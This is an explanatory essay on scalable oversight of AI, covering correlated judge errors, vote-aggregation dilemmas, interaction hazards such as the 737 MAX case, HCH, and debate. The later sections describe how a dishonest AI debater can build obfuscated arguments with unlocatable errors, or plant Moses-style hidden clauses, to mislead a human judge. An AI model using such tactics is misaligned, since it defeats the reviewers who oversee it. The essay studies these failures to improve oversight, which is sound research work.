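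Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member. Judges with the same individual skills but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time as a panel. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth four to six independent votes, using a calculation that treats the people as interchangeable.

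Better models still make the same mistakes as each other. The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Two versions of one small model that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

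The effective number measures a panel's evidence, not its accuracy. The majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate than that of the mixed panel of eleven, 93.3% against 91.5%, despite a much lower effective number. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat each of its members even though it was equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

A low correlation can also be misleading. To simulate judges failing together, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key on questions where judges with a known bias had strongly supported the losing response. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges looked more independent. Before relying on agreement, a board should therefore check which reviewers fail together and on what kind of question.

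### Two safety conditions and three reviewers

Even careful reviewers can disagree in a way that leaves the group contradicting itself. Suppose the hospital's plan is safe if, and only if, ventilators will have power throughout the work and every ward will have its medicines. The board asks three people to judge both conditions:

| Reviewer | Ventilators have power | Wards have medicines | Plan is safe |
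|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the plan that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the dilemma to a court example in which a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant carried it out. The court can vote on each condition and derive its verdict, or vote only on the verdict, and the two methods can give opposite results.

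Changing the voting rule doesn't make the difficulty go away. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that, when the questions are closely enough connected, no rule other than letting one person decide everything can meet four modest requirements:

- It works for any set of opinions, as long as each person is consistent.
- It gives a consistent answer to every question.
- It settles each question using only the votes on that question.
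- It accepts any answer that everyone gives.

An overseer can most easily give up the second requirement, by leaving some questions open and withholding approval until somebody has resolved them.

Douven and Romeijn show in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* that the dilemma is closely related to the lottery paradox. They treat voters like the possible outcomes of a lottery, and the share of votes for a claim like its probability. Each claim can win a majority even if no voter accepts them all, just as each ticket will probably lose although they can't all lose. Douven and Romeijn use this similarity to prove that a purely formal rule can produce contradictions even if its verdict on one claim depends on the votes on many others. Voting only on the safety conditions avoids the contradiction, but someone must first decide which claims count as the conditions.

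Fitelson (2013) describes joint work on a different standard of coherence, which avoids the usual forms of the preface paradox and the dilemma. But he and his colleagues proved that more complicated versions of the dilemma still arise under that standard.

The board could instead ask Ben and Chloe for their reasons. Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that what a group ought to believe depends on the group's evidence, not on its members' beliefs. Ben may know about the five-hour outage, and Chloe may have found a fault in the ventilators' backup supply. If they are both right, the plan fails on both conditions, although a majority accepted each one. But the votes would be the same if Ben and Chloe had each misread a page, and then the plan may be fine.

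### Three ways to count

In a simple tree, the discursive dilemma doesn't arise, because each part has one reviewer and only the root judges the whole. It can arise if several people review each part, or if every reviewer may also comment on the original question, as the checks on the question lists recommend. The board then has to choose a rule for combining the answers:

- Under a strict weakest-link rule, one "no" from any reviewer on any condition is enough to reject the plan.
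- With a majority on the parts, the reviewers vote on each condition, and the plan passes if every condition wins its vote.
- With a majority on the whole, each reviewer decides whether all the conditions hold, and the plan passes if most of them think so.

The table compares these rules using invented figures. Three reviewers judge every condition, and each judgement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The unsafe plan fails exactly one condition. Each figure in the table is the chance that the plan passes.

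| Rule | Safe plan, 2 conditions | Unsafe plan, 2 conditions | Safe plan, 10 conditions | Unsafe plan, 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 53% | 0.07% | 4% | 0.006% |
| Majority on the parts | 94% | 2.7% | 75% | 2.2% |
| Majority on the whole | 91% | 2.3% | 28% | 0.4% |

The weakest-link rule gives the most protection, but with ten conditions hardly any safe plans would pass. Managers would probably start overruling objections, and the protection would disappear. A majority on the parts works best for a long list of conditions, but it produces more false approvals. If the three reviewers always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give the same result as a single reviewer. With two conditions, a safe plan would then pass 81% of the time and an unsafe one 9%.

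Majority voting works well against random slips but badly when one reviewer knows something the others don't. If three electricians had reviewed the main switch and only one knew what happens after a failed safety test, the other two would have outvoted him. For a plan that could kill patients, it seems best to let any "no" stop the process until somebody has investigated the reason for it. This keeps most of the protection of the weakest-link rule, and a mistaken objection delays the plan only for as long as it takes to answer.

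### Ought's test with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an early test of a weakest-link rule with human judges. For each argument, an expert read a film review from Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

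Each judge saw one step, such as a claim and the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true without reading the review. In the steps at the top of the tree, judges had to assume that the smaller claims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments, including those on shorter versions of the same arguments. The full versions had about four steps each. Without any evidence, people did no better than chance at guessing which claims were true.

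The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates. The best settings came close to relying on the most sceptical judge. A step passed if nearly every judge thought it was at least 23% likely to be right. Under these settings, the method accepted ten true claims and one false one, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true (its precision). But it accepted only 42% of all the true claims (its recall).

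Other reasonable settings did much worse. When Ought used the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to be above 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and recall was 0.50. The method then accepted 12 true claims and eight or nine false ones (Ought's figures differ by one). When Ought used the middle estimate, which is closer to a majority vote, and required 75%, precision was again 0.60 and recall was only 0.25. Relying on the sceptics helped because most judges leaned towards believing what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

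If one plan in ten were unsafe, as in the earlier example, approval under the best settings would reduce the chance that a plan was unsafe from 10% to about 1%, while approval under the second settings would reduce it only to about 7%. However, Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, so they would probably do less well on new arguments. The single false approval also came from only 25 cases, which are too few to establish a low error rate. A later section explains how to measure one.

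Ought looked at the false claims that passed and found two main difficulties. The first was noticing that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer wanted people to see the film's politics. The judges assumed this, but the reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, which can't show that something is missing from it.

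The other difficulty was that the evidence against a claim was sometimes spread across the whole text. One argument was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, supported by a quotation in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out from several remarks, including one that a member of the group had finished college. But a quotation could be at most 200 characters long, and no passage of that length could correct the impression.

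The method rejected some true claims for a similar reason. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film seem original without ever calling it original, and a few short quotations don't convey the effect. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims under the second settings.

Ought suggested letting critics make objections in their own words and breaking the harder steps into smaller ones. The first change would help the hospital, because a reviewer could then write that nothing in part 17 covers an outage longer than two hours. Smaller steps are less certain to help when the evidence is spread out, since each judge would see even less of it. Ought couldn't show that the full arguments worked better than the shorter ones.

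The experiment has other weaknesses. Ought's own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a small tree. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judges who said it had affected them. The experiment is still useful evidence that people who see only one step can catch some bad arguments, and that the rule for combining their answers can matter as much as the answers.

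### Experts who can only say no

Ought's judges had to decide whether a claim was true. Specialists facing a problem that crosses several fields often can't do that, but they may still rule out some answers. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's heart isn't the problem without knowing what is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, published in October 2025, describes how to use these judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

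The method needs multiple-choice questions with K possible answers and one expert for each answer. For every question, the organisers pick an expert at random and ask whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" only rules out one wrong answer. The organisers then take the questions where the expert said no and calculate q, the share on which the AI system avoided the answer the expert had ruled out.

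The share q is higher than the system's true accuracy, A, because a wrong answer often isn't the particular one that the expert ruled out. When the system is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having picked that answer, so

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If each question has four possible answers, a system that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time is right about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time. The organisers can estimate this accuracy even though no expert has identified the correct answer to any of these questions.

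A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the organisers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get an equally precise estimate. This is about four times as many in the example above, but 71 times with 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time. In a test on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, full answers gave an estimated accuracy of 19%. The "no" answers alone gave 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. On summaries of medical papers, where there were more data and the system was more accurate, the two estimates were 70% and 69%. Combining both kinds of answer usually gave the most stable estimate.

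The researchers also used these estimates as scores in an automatic search for better ways to organise AI systems. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, so "no" answers can help improve an AI system as well as assess it.

The researchers generated the "expert" answers in these tests from the known correct ones, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how well real experts would do. The formula also magnifies mistakes. In the example with four possible answers, if 5% of the "no" answers wrongly excluded the correct option, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%.

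The method also measures an AI system's average accuracy over many questions, which differs from approving one plan. A hospital could use it to decide how far to trust the system that wrote the plan, if it had enough similar questions with a fixed list of answers. The researchers suggest using the method to find software faults by asking each engineer whether the fault is in their own component. As with the hospital's 40 parts, every engineer could correctly say no if the fault lay in how the components work together.

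## Finding dangers that no single part contains

Two parts of the hospital's plan are enough to create a danger that neither contains. Under Part 9, in the power branch, electricians will disconnect the backup generator for ten minutes one night to move its cables, while the wards are running on it. The reviewer, an engineer, approves this because every infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate, has a battery that lasts for hours. Under Part 22, in the medication branch, the new pumps will reuse the old pumps' batteries, so in that same week the hospital will send the batteries to the manufacturer for testing and run the pumps from the wall sockets. The reviewer, a pharmacy technician, approves this because the sockets have a backup generator.

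Both reviewers are right about their own part. If the hospital carries out both parts, the pumps will stop for ten minutes, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous drip could die. No rule for counting votes would catch this interaction hazard, because nobody voted no. Reading either part more carefully wouldn't help, because each reviewer relied on something that is true of the hospital today but that another part of the plan will change.

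### The cost of comparing everything

One remedy is to compare every pair of parts. Forty parts make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If each pair takes a reviewer an hour to read and think about, the job takes 780 hours, or about 20 hours for each of the 40 leaf reviewers. A hospital could spare that time for a project that might kill patients.

The current tree covers few of these pairs. Each of the five middle reviewers is responsible for eight parts, which make 28 pairs, so together they could compare at most 140. The other 640 pairs, including parts 9 and 22, span two branches and come together only at the root, where the chief operating officer reads five one-line reports.

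Some dangers arise only when three parts combine. Suppose the hospital also keeps charged spare pumps in a basement store. Nurses could fetch these if the batteries were away and the generator was off, so parts 9 and 22 would be safe together. But if the builders have sealed the basement that week, nurses can't reach the spares, and the pumps in use stop. Any two of these three parts are safe without the third, so someone who compared all 780 pairs would find nothing wrong. There are 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 groups of three. If checking each group takes an hour and a half and the leaf reviewers divide the groups among themselves, each reviewer would need about nine weeks of full-time work.

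A plan with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs of parts and 167 billion triples. Nobody needs to compare most of these, because the parts are unrelated, like the resurfacing of the car park and the choice of label printers. But somebody has to decide which ones to skip, and parts that do affect each other can have titles that look unrelated, such as "Relocation of generator cables" and "Preparation of pump accessories".

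### When separate checks are enough

Reviewers don't have to compare parts if each part meets a condition of its own and the conditions together make the plan safe. Engineers who verify software and hardware call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Write Aᵢ for what part i assumes about the rest of the plan, and Gᵢ for what it guarantees in return. The plan is safe if three things are true:

- For every part, if Aᵢ holds, the part delivers Gᵢ.
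- The guarantees together make every assumption true.
- The guarantees together imply that the plan is safe.

A leaf reviewer can check her own part without reading any other. Somebody still has to look at all the guarantees together, but can work from 40 short statements instead of 600 pages.

For example, the hospital could reserve two to three on Tuesday morning for power cuts. No part would be allowed to leave a ward's sockets dead outside that hour, or to leave a pump in use without a charged battery during it. Every pump would then always have a live socket or a charged battery, so none could stop for lack of power. Part 22's reviewer would find that it breaks these rules even without having heard of part 9. Forty separate checks and this short argument replace the 780 comparisons, and they also rule out this danger for groups of three or more parts.

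The argument must not be circular. Suppose the electricians promise to postpone the power cut if the pharmacy warns them that the batteries are away, and the pharmacy promises to warn them if they announce a cut. Both teams can keep their promises while nobody says anything. The usual solution is to put the promises in order. If the electricians must announce every cut a week ahead, whatever anyone else does, the pharmacy always has an announcement to respond to. More generally, it is enough to show that every guarantee holds at the start, and that each one holds at the next moment if all of them have held so far.

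Assume-guarantee reasoning works only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Whoever wrote the rule about Tuesday morning knew that pumps need power, but the rule doesn't cover whether the new pumps will interfere with the new wireless network. It can also be stricter than necessary, for example by stopping staff from removing the batteries on a ward where no patient needs a pump.

### What one bit can reveal

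An example from mathematics shows how much a tree of reviewers can work out without any of them understanding the whole plan. Suppose each of the 40 parts contains a 0 or a 1, and the plan is safe only if the number of 1s is odd. No check of two, three or even 39 parts can show whether the plan is safe, because the unread parts could still make the number odd or even.

Yet the tree can find the answer. Each leaf reviewer passes up her digit. Each middle reviewer reports whether the eight digits below him include an odd number of 1s. The chief operating officer counts how many of the five said "odd", and if that count is odd, so is the total. This takes 45 messages of one bit each, and nobody has to see more than eight digits.

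The hospital might face a real version of this. Suppose a switch moves intensive care between the old power supply and the new one. The unit starts on the old supply, which builders will remove at the end. Several parts of the plan tell an electrician to throw the switch, each for a good reason. If the plan contains an odd number of these instructions, the unit ends up on the new supply, but an even number leaves it on the old one, and it loses power when the builders remove that supply.

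The tree could find this danger despite each reviewer's limited view, but only if someone knew to ask the leaf reviewers the right question. Each leaf reviewer already passes up one bit, but it answers "is your part safe?" rather than "does your part throw the switch an odd number of times?" Forty answers of yes to the first question are consistent with either outcome, so no amount of thought at the root can recover the missing information.

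Comparing pairs requires less, because nobody has to think of the danger beforehand, as long as someone who sees both parts side by side would recognise it. This is the main reason to compare pairs even when the hospital also has a list of guarantees.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation reviewers missed an interaction hazard that contributed to two crashes. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

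The new engines on the MAX tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. So Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures this angle. On both flights, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

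The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had assessed this danger. In a flight simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator never had to handle these warnings while responding to the tail movement.

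Boeing assumed that crews would quickly recognise and correct the movement, and it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but they had not responded as Boeing expected either.

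The pilots' attention played the same role here as the pumps' power supply did in the hospital. Boeing's older assumptions about how crews would cope with a false sensor reading came from aircraft on which the reading set off alarms but did not activate MCAS. Its assessment of MCAS assumed that crews would cope when MCAS pushed the nose down, but the assessment did not consider the alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had made the older assumptions invalid under some conditions, and that Boeing had carried them over without formally validating them.

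Nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing spread its safety analyses over several documents and reused parts of the previous model's analyses. It also recorded its assumptions on separate sheets instead of in the database that held its design requirements. The reviewers saw no obvious way for engineers to learn that a later change had made an assumption false. This is how assume-guarantee reasoning fails in practice. Each analysis may be sound given its assumptions, but nobody keeps checking that the rest of the design still satisfies them.

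Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots then tested the hazard again in the simulator, and Boeing did not change the hazard's rating. The FAA certified Revision E of the software, but the international team found no documented safety analysis of any version after Revision C, which covered only high speeds.

Boeing also relied on a worst case, in which one angle sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading. That was already catastrophic, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it didn't separately examine what one faulty sensor would do. A hospital could make the same mistake by planning for a total blackout and assuming that the plan also covers a ten-minute power cut on one ward. The blackout is worse, but the shorter cut may call for different precautions, and staff are less likely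 to have prepared for it.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The rule for modified aircraft let Boeing leave areas of the old design unassessed if the changes didn't affect them. Deciding that a change doesn't affect an area is a judgement about interactions, and reviewers can easily get it wrong if they make it before looking for any. The inspector general still lists a recommendation to update the rule as open.

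However, the case is an imperfect test of divided review. Someone who looked at MCAS alone could have noticed that it didn't compare the two sensors before acting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf, and it believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It praised aviation's overall safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and reviewers had divided up the work on those aircraft too.

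The team didn't object to spreading a safety analysis over several documents, as long as they were well organised and followed each function from beginning to end. Such an analysis was feasible. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing completed an integrated safety assessment in August 2020, 17 months after the second crash, and that the board accepted it.

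### Robert Moses's laws

Nobody intended parts 9 and 22 to be dangerous together, but whoever writes a plan can also create such a danger deliberately. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, who study debate as a way to supervise AI, take an example from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gave himself enormous power by carefully placing a few phrases in them, and the legislators who sponsored and passed the laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him.

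The legislators could have read every word, but they didn't know, as Moses did, what the words would do once they became law. More readers of the same kind would probably not have helped, and dividing the text among them would have made the effect harder for any of them to notice. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that trusting a law written by an AI model seems to require expert lawyers to check the whole text, which would be very expensive to do for every training example. They hope that a second AI system, as skilled at drafting as the first, could find the phrases that matter and show them to a human judge.

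The hospital board can sensibly look for accidental dangers by first comparing parts of the plan that share equipment or dates. If an AI system wrote the plan, the board should also have people compare some pairs chosen at random, because that choice doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the danger lies. This can't replace a skilled critic, since comparing 78 random pairs, a tenth of the total, would have only a 10% chance of including one particular dangerous pair.

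### Whether harmless parts make a harmless whole

Researchers have long disagreed about whether HCH, the tree of copies, would be safe if every person in it meant well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argues that a system made of good people isn't itself good without some further assumption. He imagines training kind and moral people to operate the parts of a simple computer. If none of them can see what the whole computer is doing, their kindness has no effect on what it does. Even if they are allowed to break the rules, they won't know when to. He compares them to the man in Searle's Chinese room, who doesn't understand the Chinese messages he writes and so couldn't use his position to order the food he likes.

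Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. He thinks nobody could explain it with everyday metaphors to someone who doesn't know calculus. Suppose each person in the tree starts with only arithmetic and has to stop after a day, which is long enough to learn algebra. If the tree still produced a design that used this method, he argues, its members would have carried out steps they didn't understand and couldn't have judged whether the design would do good or harm.

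Christiano agrees that a system made of well-meaning parts isn't automatically well-meaning, but he argues that a system turns against its users because something inside it is optimising for the wrong goal. He therefore wants to begin with agents that don't do this and to keep harmful optimisation out of each round of amplification. He accepts that the scheme fails if the members together carry out a harmful search without knowing it. He thought the real disagreement was over whether people can divide up difficult thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments.

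Christiano's argument is more relevant to Moses's laws than to the pump batteries. Nothing in the hospital was optimising for the pumps to stop, and a tree in which no one had bad intentions could still approve both parts. He could reply that such a tree lacks ability, and that a larger or better-trained one would notice the danger. The question would then be whether trees get better at noticing such dangers as they grow.

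John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts it because of his experience of bureaucracies. In an essay he called deliberately one-sided, he argued that large organisations work badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He thinks the main reason is that good ways of dividing a problem are rare and hard to find. Judging an answer is also hard without knowing the subject. A manager who can't tell a real expert from a fake probably can't tell which of her advisers can, and adding more advisers doesn't solve this. Persuasive messages may also rise through the tree whether or not they are true, because people at every level choose what to pass on.

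Defenders of HCH and other critics of the comparison have made three main replies:

- **Copies share the same goals.** Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, pointed out that economic theories mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear.
- **The tree can afford to be wasteful.** One defender suggested that HCH could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness. The person at the top could pass the original question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work.
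- **Copies can share one good procedure.** Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted that if every member is the same AI model, someone has to work out how they should cooperate only once. In a human organisation, the effort grows with the number of people who must learn the procedure. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that such a procedure should then be central to the proposals and that people should test it now.

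The pump example suggests that shared goals would help less than Wei Dai's argument implies. The engineer and the technician both wanted to keep patients safe, but neither knew what the other was relying on. A commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked but would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which greatly reduced the negotiation. They had struggled because it was hard to know how much each activity mattered to the others, not because they were selfish.

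The reply about wasted effort is stronger. The ten-level tree described earlier would contain about 1.1 billion people, enough to assign 22 to every pair of parts in a plan with 10,000 parts. They could find many dangers that nobody had predicted, because each person would only have to recognise a problem while looking at both parts. But the tree would have fewer than one person for every hundred groups of three parts, and it wouldn't help if recognising the danger took months of study. Wentworth also objects that extra effort helps only if the person at the top knows how to direct it. If everyone in the tree overlooks a danger that nobody outside it knows about, watching them work won't reveal the omission.

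Neither side has decisive evidence. Wentworth relies mainly on his own experience, including at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly did share a goal. Nobody has run a tree of a billion copies. But his argument fits a hospital with 46 reviewers better than the replies do, because the hospital's reviewers are not identical and its labour is limited.

An engineer in the same discussion described a more practical solution. He said a team of ten can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge of the project largely overlaps. On his own projects, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a software change, which nobody would have found by studying the laser alone. He thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time. For a review, this suggests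 making sure the reviewers' knowledge of the plan overlaps instead of dividing the plan as finely as possible.

### How to search across the parts

The hospital could combine several of these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Work backwards from the harm.** Before anyone reads the plan, ask nurses, doctors and engineers to list the ways in which the project could kill or injure a patient. For each one, write down what would have to go wrong together. A pump stops if its socket is dead and its battery is missing or flat. Then search the whole plan for anything that could cause either condition. This leads to parts 9 and 22 without comparing all 780 pairs. Aircraft engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree.
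2. **List what each part changes and what it needs.** Ask every leaf reviewer to record both, with dates, however trivial they seem. The reviewer of part 9 would write that it needs charged pump batteries on Tuesday night. The reviewer of part 22 would write that it removes them from Monday to Friday.
3. **Sort the lists by object and date.** All the entries about pump batteries then appear together, whichever branch they came from. One person should look for needs that conflict with a change, and for needs that no part has guaranteed. "The pumps have batteries" isn't an adequate answer unless it will still be true on the night.
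4. **Compare parts directly.** Start with pairs from different branches that use the same equipment, rooms, staff or hours, and add some at random. If the hospital can afford all 780 pairs, it should compare them all. Give each reviewer several pairs that include her own part, so that she learns what the neighbouring parts rely on.
5. **Follow one ward through the work.** Ask a nurse who works nights to go through the week hour by hour, using every part that affects her ward. She may notice combinations of three or more changes that would take far too long to find by comparing every triple.
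6. **Rehearse the cause as well as the effect.** Boeing's simulator test left out the faulty sensor and therefore the alarms. The hospital shouldn't just tell staff in an empty ward that a pump has stopped. It should cut the power there, with the pumps set up as they will be that week, and see what else fails at the same time. It should also test what happens if staff don't respond as the plan assumes.
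7. **Repeat the search when the plan changes.** One named person should have the authority to reopen an approval. If the manufacturer moves the battery tests by a week, she should check every entry about batteries again, even if the reviewer of part 22 considers the change minor.

If these steps keep finding new dangers, the board should ask for a plan with fewer connections rather than add reviewers. Splitting the project into two stages of 20 parts each would cut the number of pairs from 780 to 380, as long as the hospital finishes the first stage before starting the second and nothing left over from the first affects the second.

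## When an argument is wrong and nobody can find the error

These searches take a lot of work because the hospital's staff don't know where the danger is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving the search to a second AI system, as skilled as the one that wrote the plan. The two systems debate, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope with Robert Moses's laws was also that someone as skilled as their drafter would find the danger.

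In a recursive debate, each round deals with one claim from the round before. A debate about the hospital's plan might go like this:

1. The defender argues that the plan is safe because of several smaller claims, one of which is that no infusion pump will stop.
2. The critic disputes that claim.
3. The defender supports it with still smaller claims, including that every pump will have a charged battery on Tuesday night.
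4. The critic disputes this too, and points to the page on which the plan sends the batteries away for testing. The judge reads that page.

Whoever is right about the page wins the whole debate. If every claim rests on ten others and the debate lasts six rounds, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom level, and the judge checks only one of them. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge who does only quick calculations can use debate to settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class covers every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

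Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because the critic has to know which claim to dispute in every round. The judge also ends up understanding very little of the plan. If it survives, she has learned only that one small claim is true, and she has to trust that the critic would have attacked a weaker claim if there had been one.

### Physics debates with human participants

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more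 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Free-form debates were far from reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore required each argument to consist of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and made a disputed objection the subject of the next round.

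Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by deciding late in the debate what an early statement had meant. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the statement was made. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what came later. For human debaters, who can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

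The team had more trouble with another tactic. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

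### The factors of RSA-2048

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had found when they wrote. The debaters have to say whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater can prove that a number has smaller factors without finding any of them. If n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't require finding its factors, 3 and 5. Tests of this kind are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

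The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so, in a slightly tidied version of the example, this debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. Exactly one is false, because exactly one of the number's two prime factors is below its square root. If the dishonest debater chooses X well, the honest debater can't tell which claim to attack. A debater who could always tell could find the smaller factor by making the same choice about a thousand times, halving the range each time.

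So the honest debater guesses. If the guess is wrong, the debate moves to a true claim, which the dishonest debater can safely defend. If it is right, the dishonest debater splits the range again. After 20 rounds there are 2²⁰ ranges, and the honest debater has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having reached the one that contains the factor.

The honest debater gains nothing by insisting that the dishonest argument must contain an error, because the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. Every step of the honest argument and nearly every step of the dishonest one are correct, so a judge who checks a few steps will see no difference.

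Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of the test is far easier than factoring the number, so failing to find an error in the proof is much stronger evidence than failing to factor the number. Other obfuscated arguments are harder to tell from honest ones, and the two researchers' method for building such arguments works on many subjects.

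Suppose both debaters know from experience with similar projects that the hospital's plan is unsafe, but one of them has to defend it. The defender picks something that nobody is sure about, such as whether an old cable in the basement can carry the full load, and argues:

- The cable can carry the full load.
- If the cable can carry the full load, the plan is safe.

Again, exactly one of these claims is false. If the cable can carry the load, the second is false, because the plan is unsafe anyway. If it can't, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. The defender can support each claim in the same way, using another uncertain fact. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. The critic can at best say that each is 99.9% likely to be true, which is a weak objection. Nobody, including the defender, knows how to find this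 error, which makes it different from the accidental errors discussed earlier.

Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

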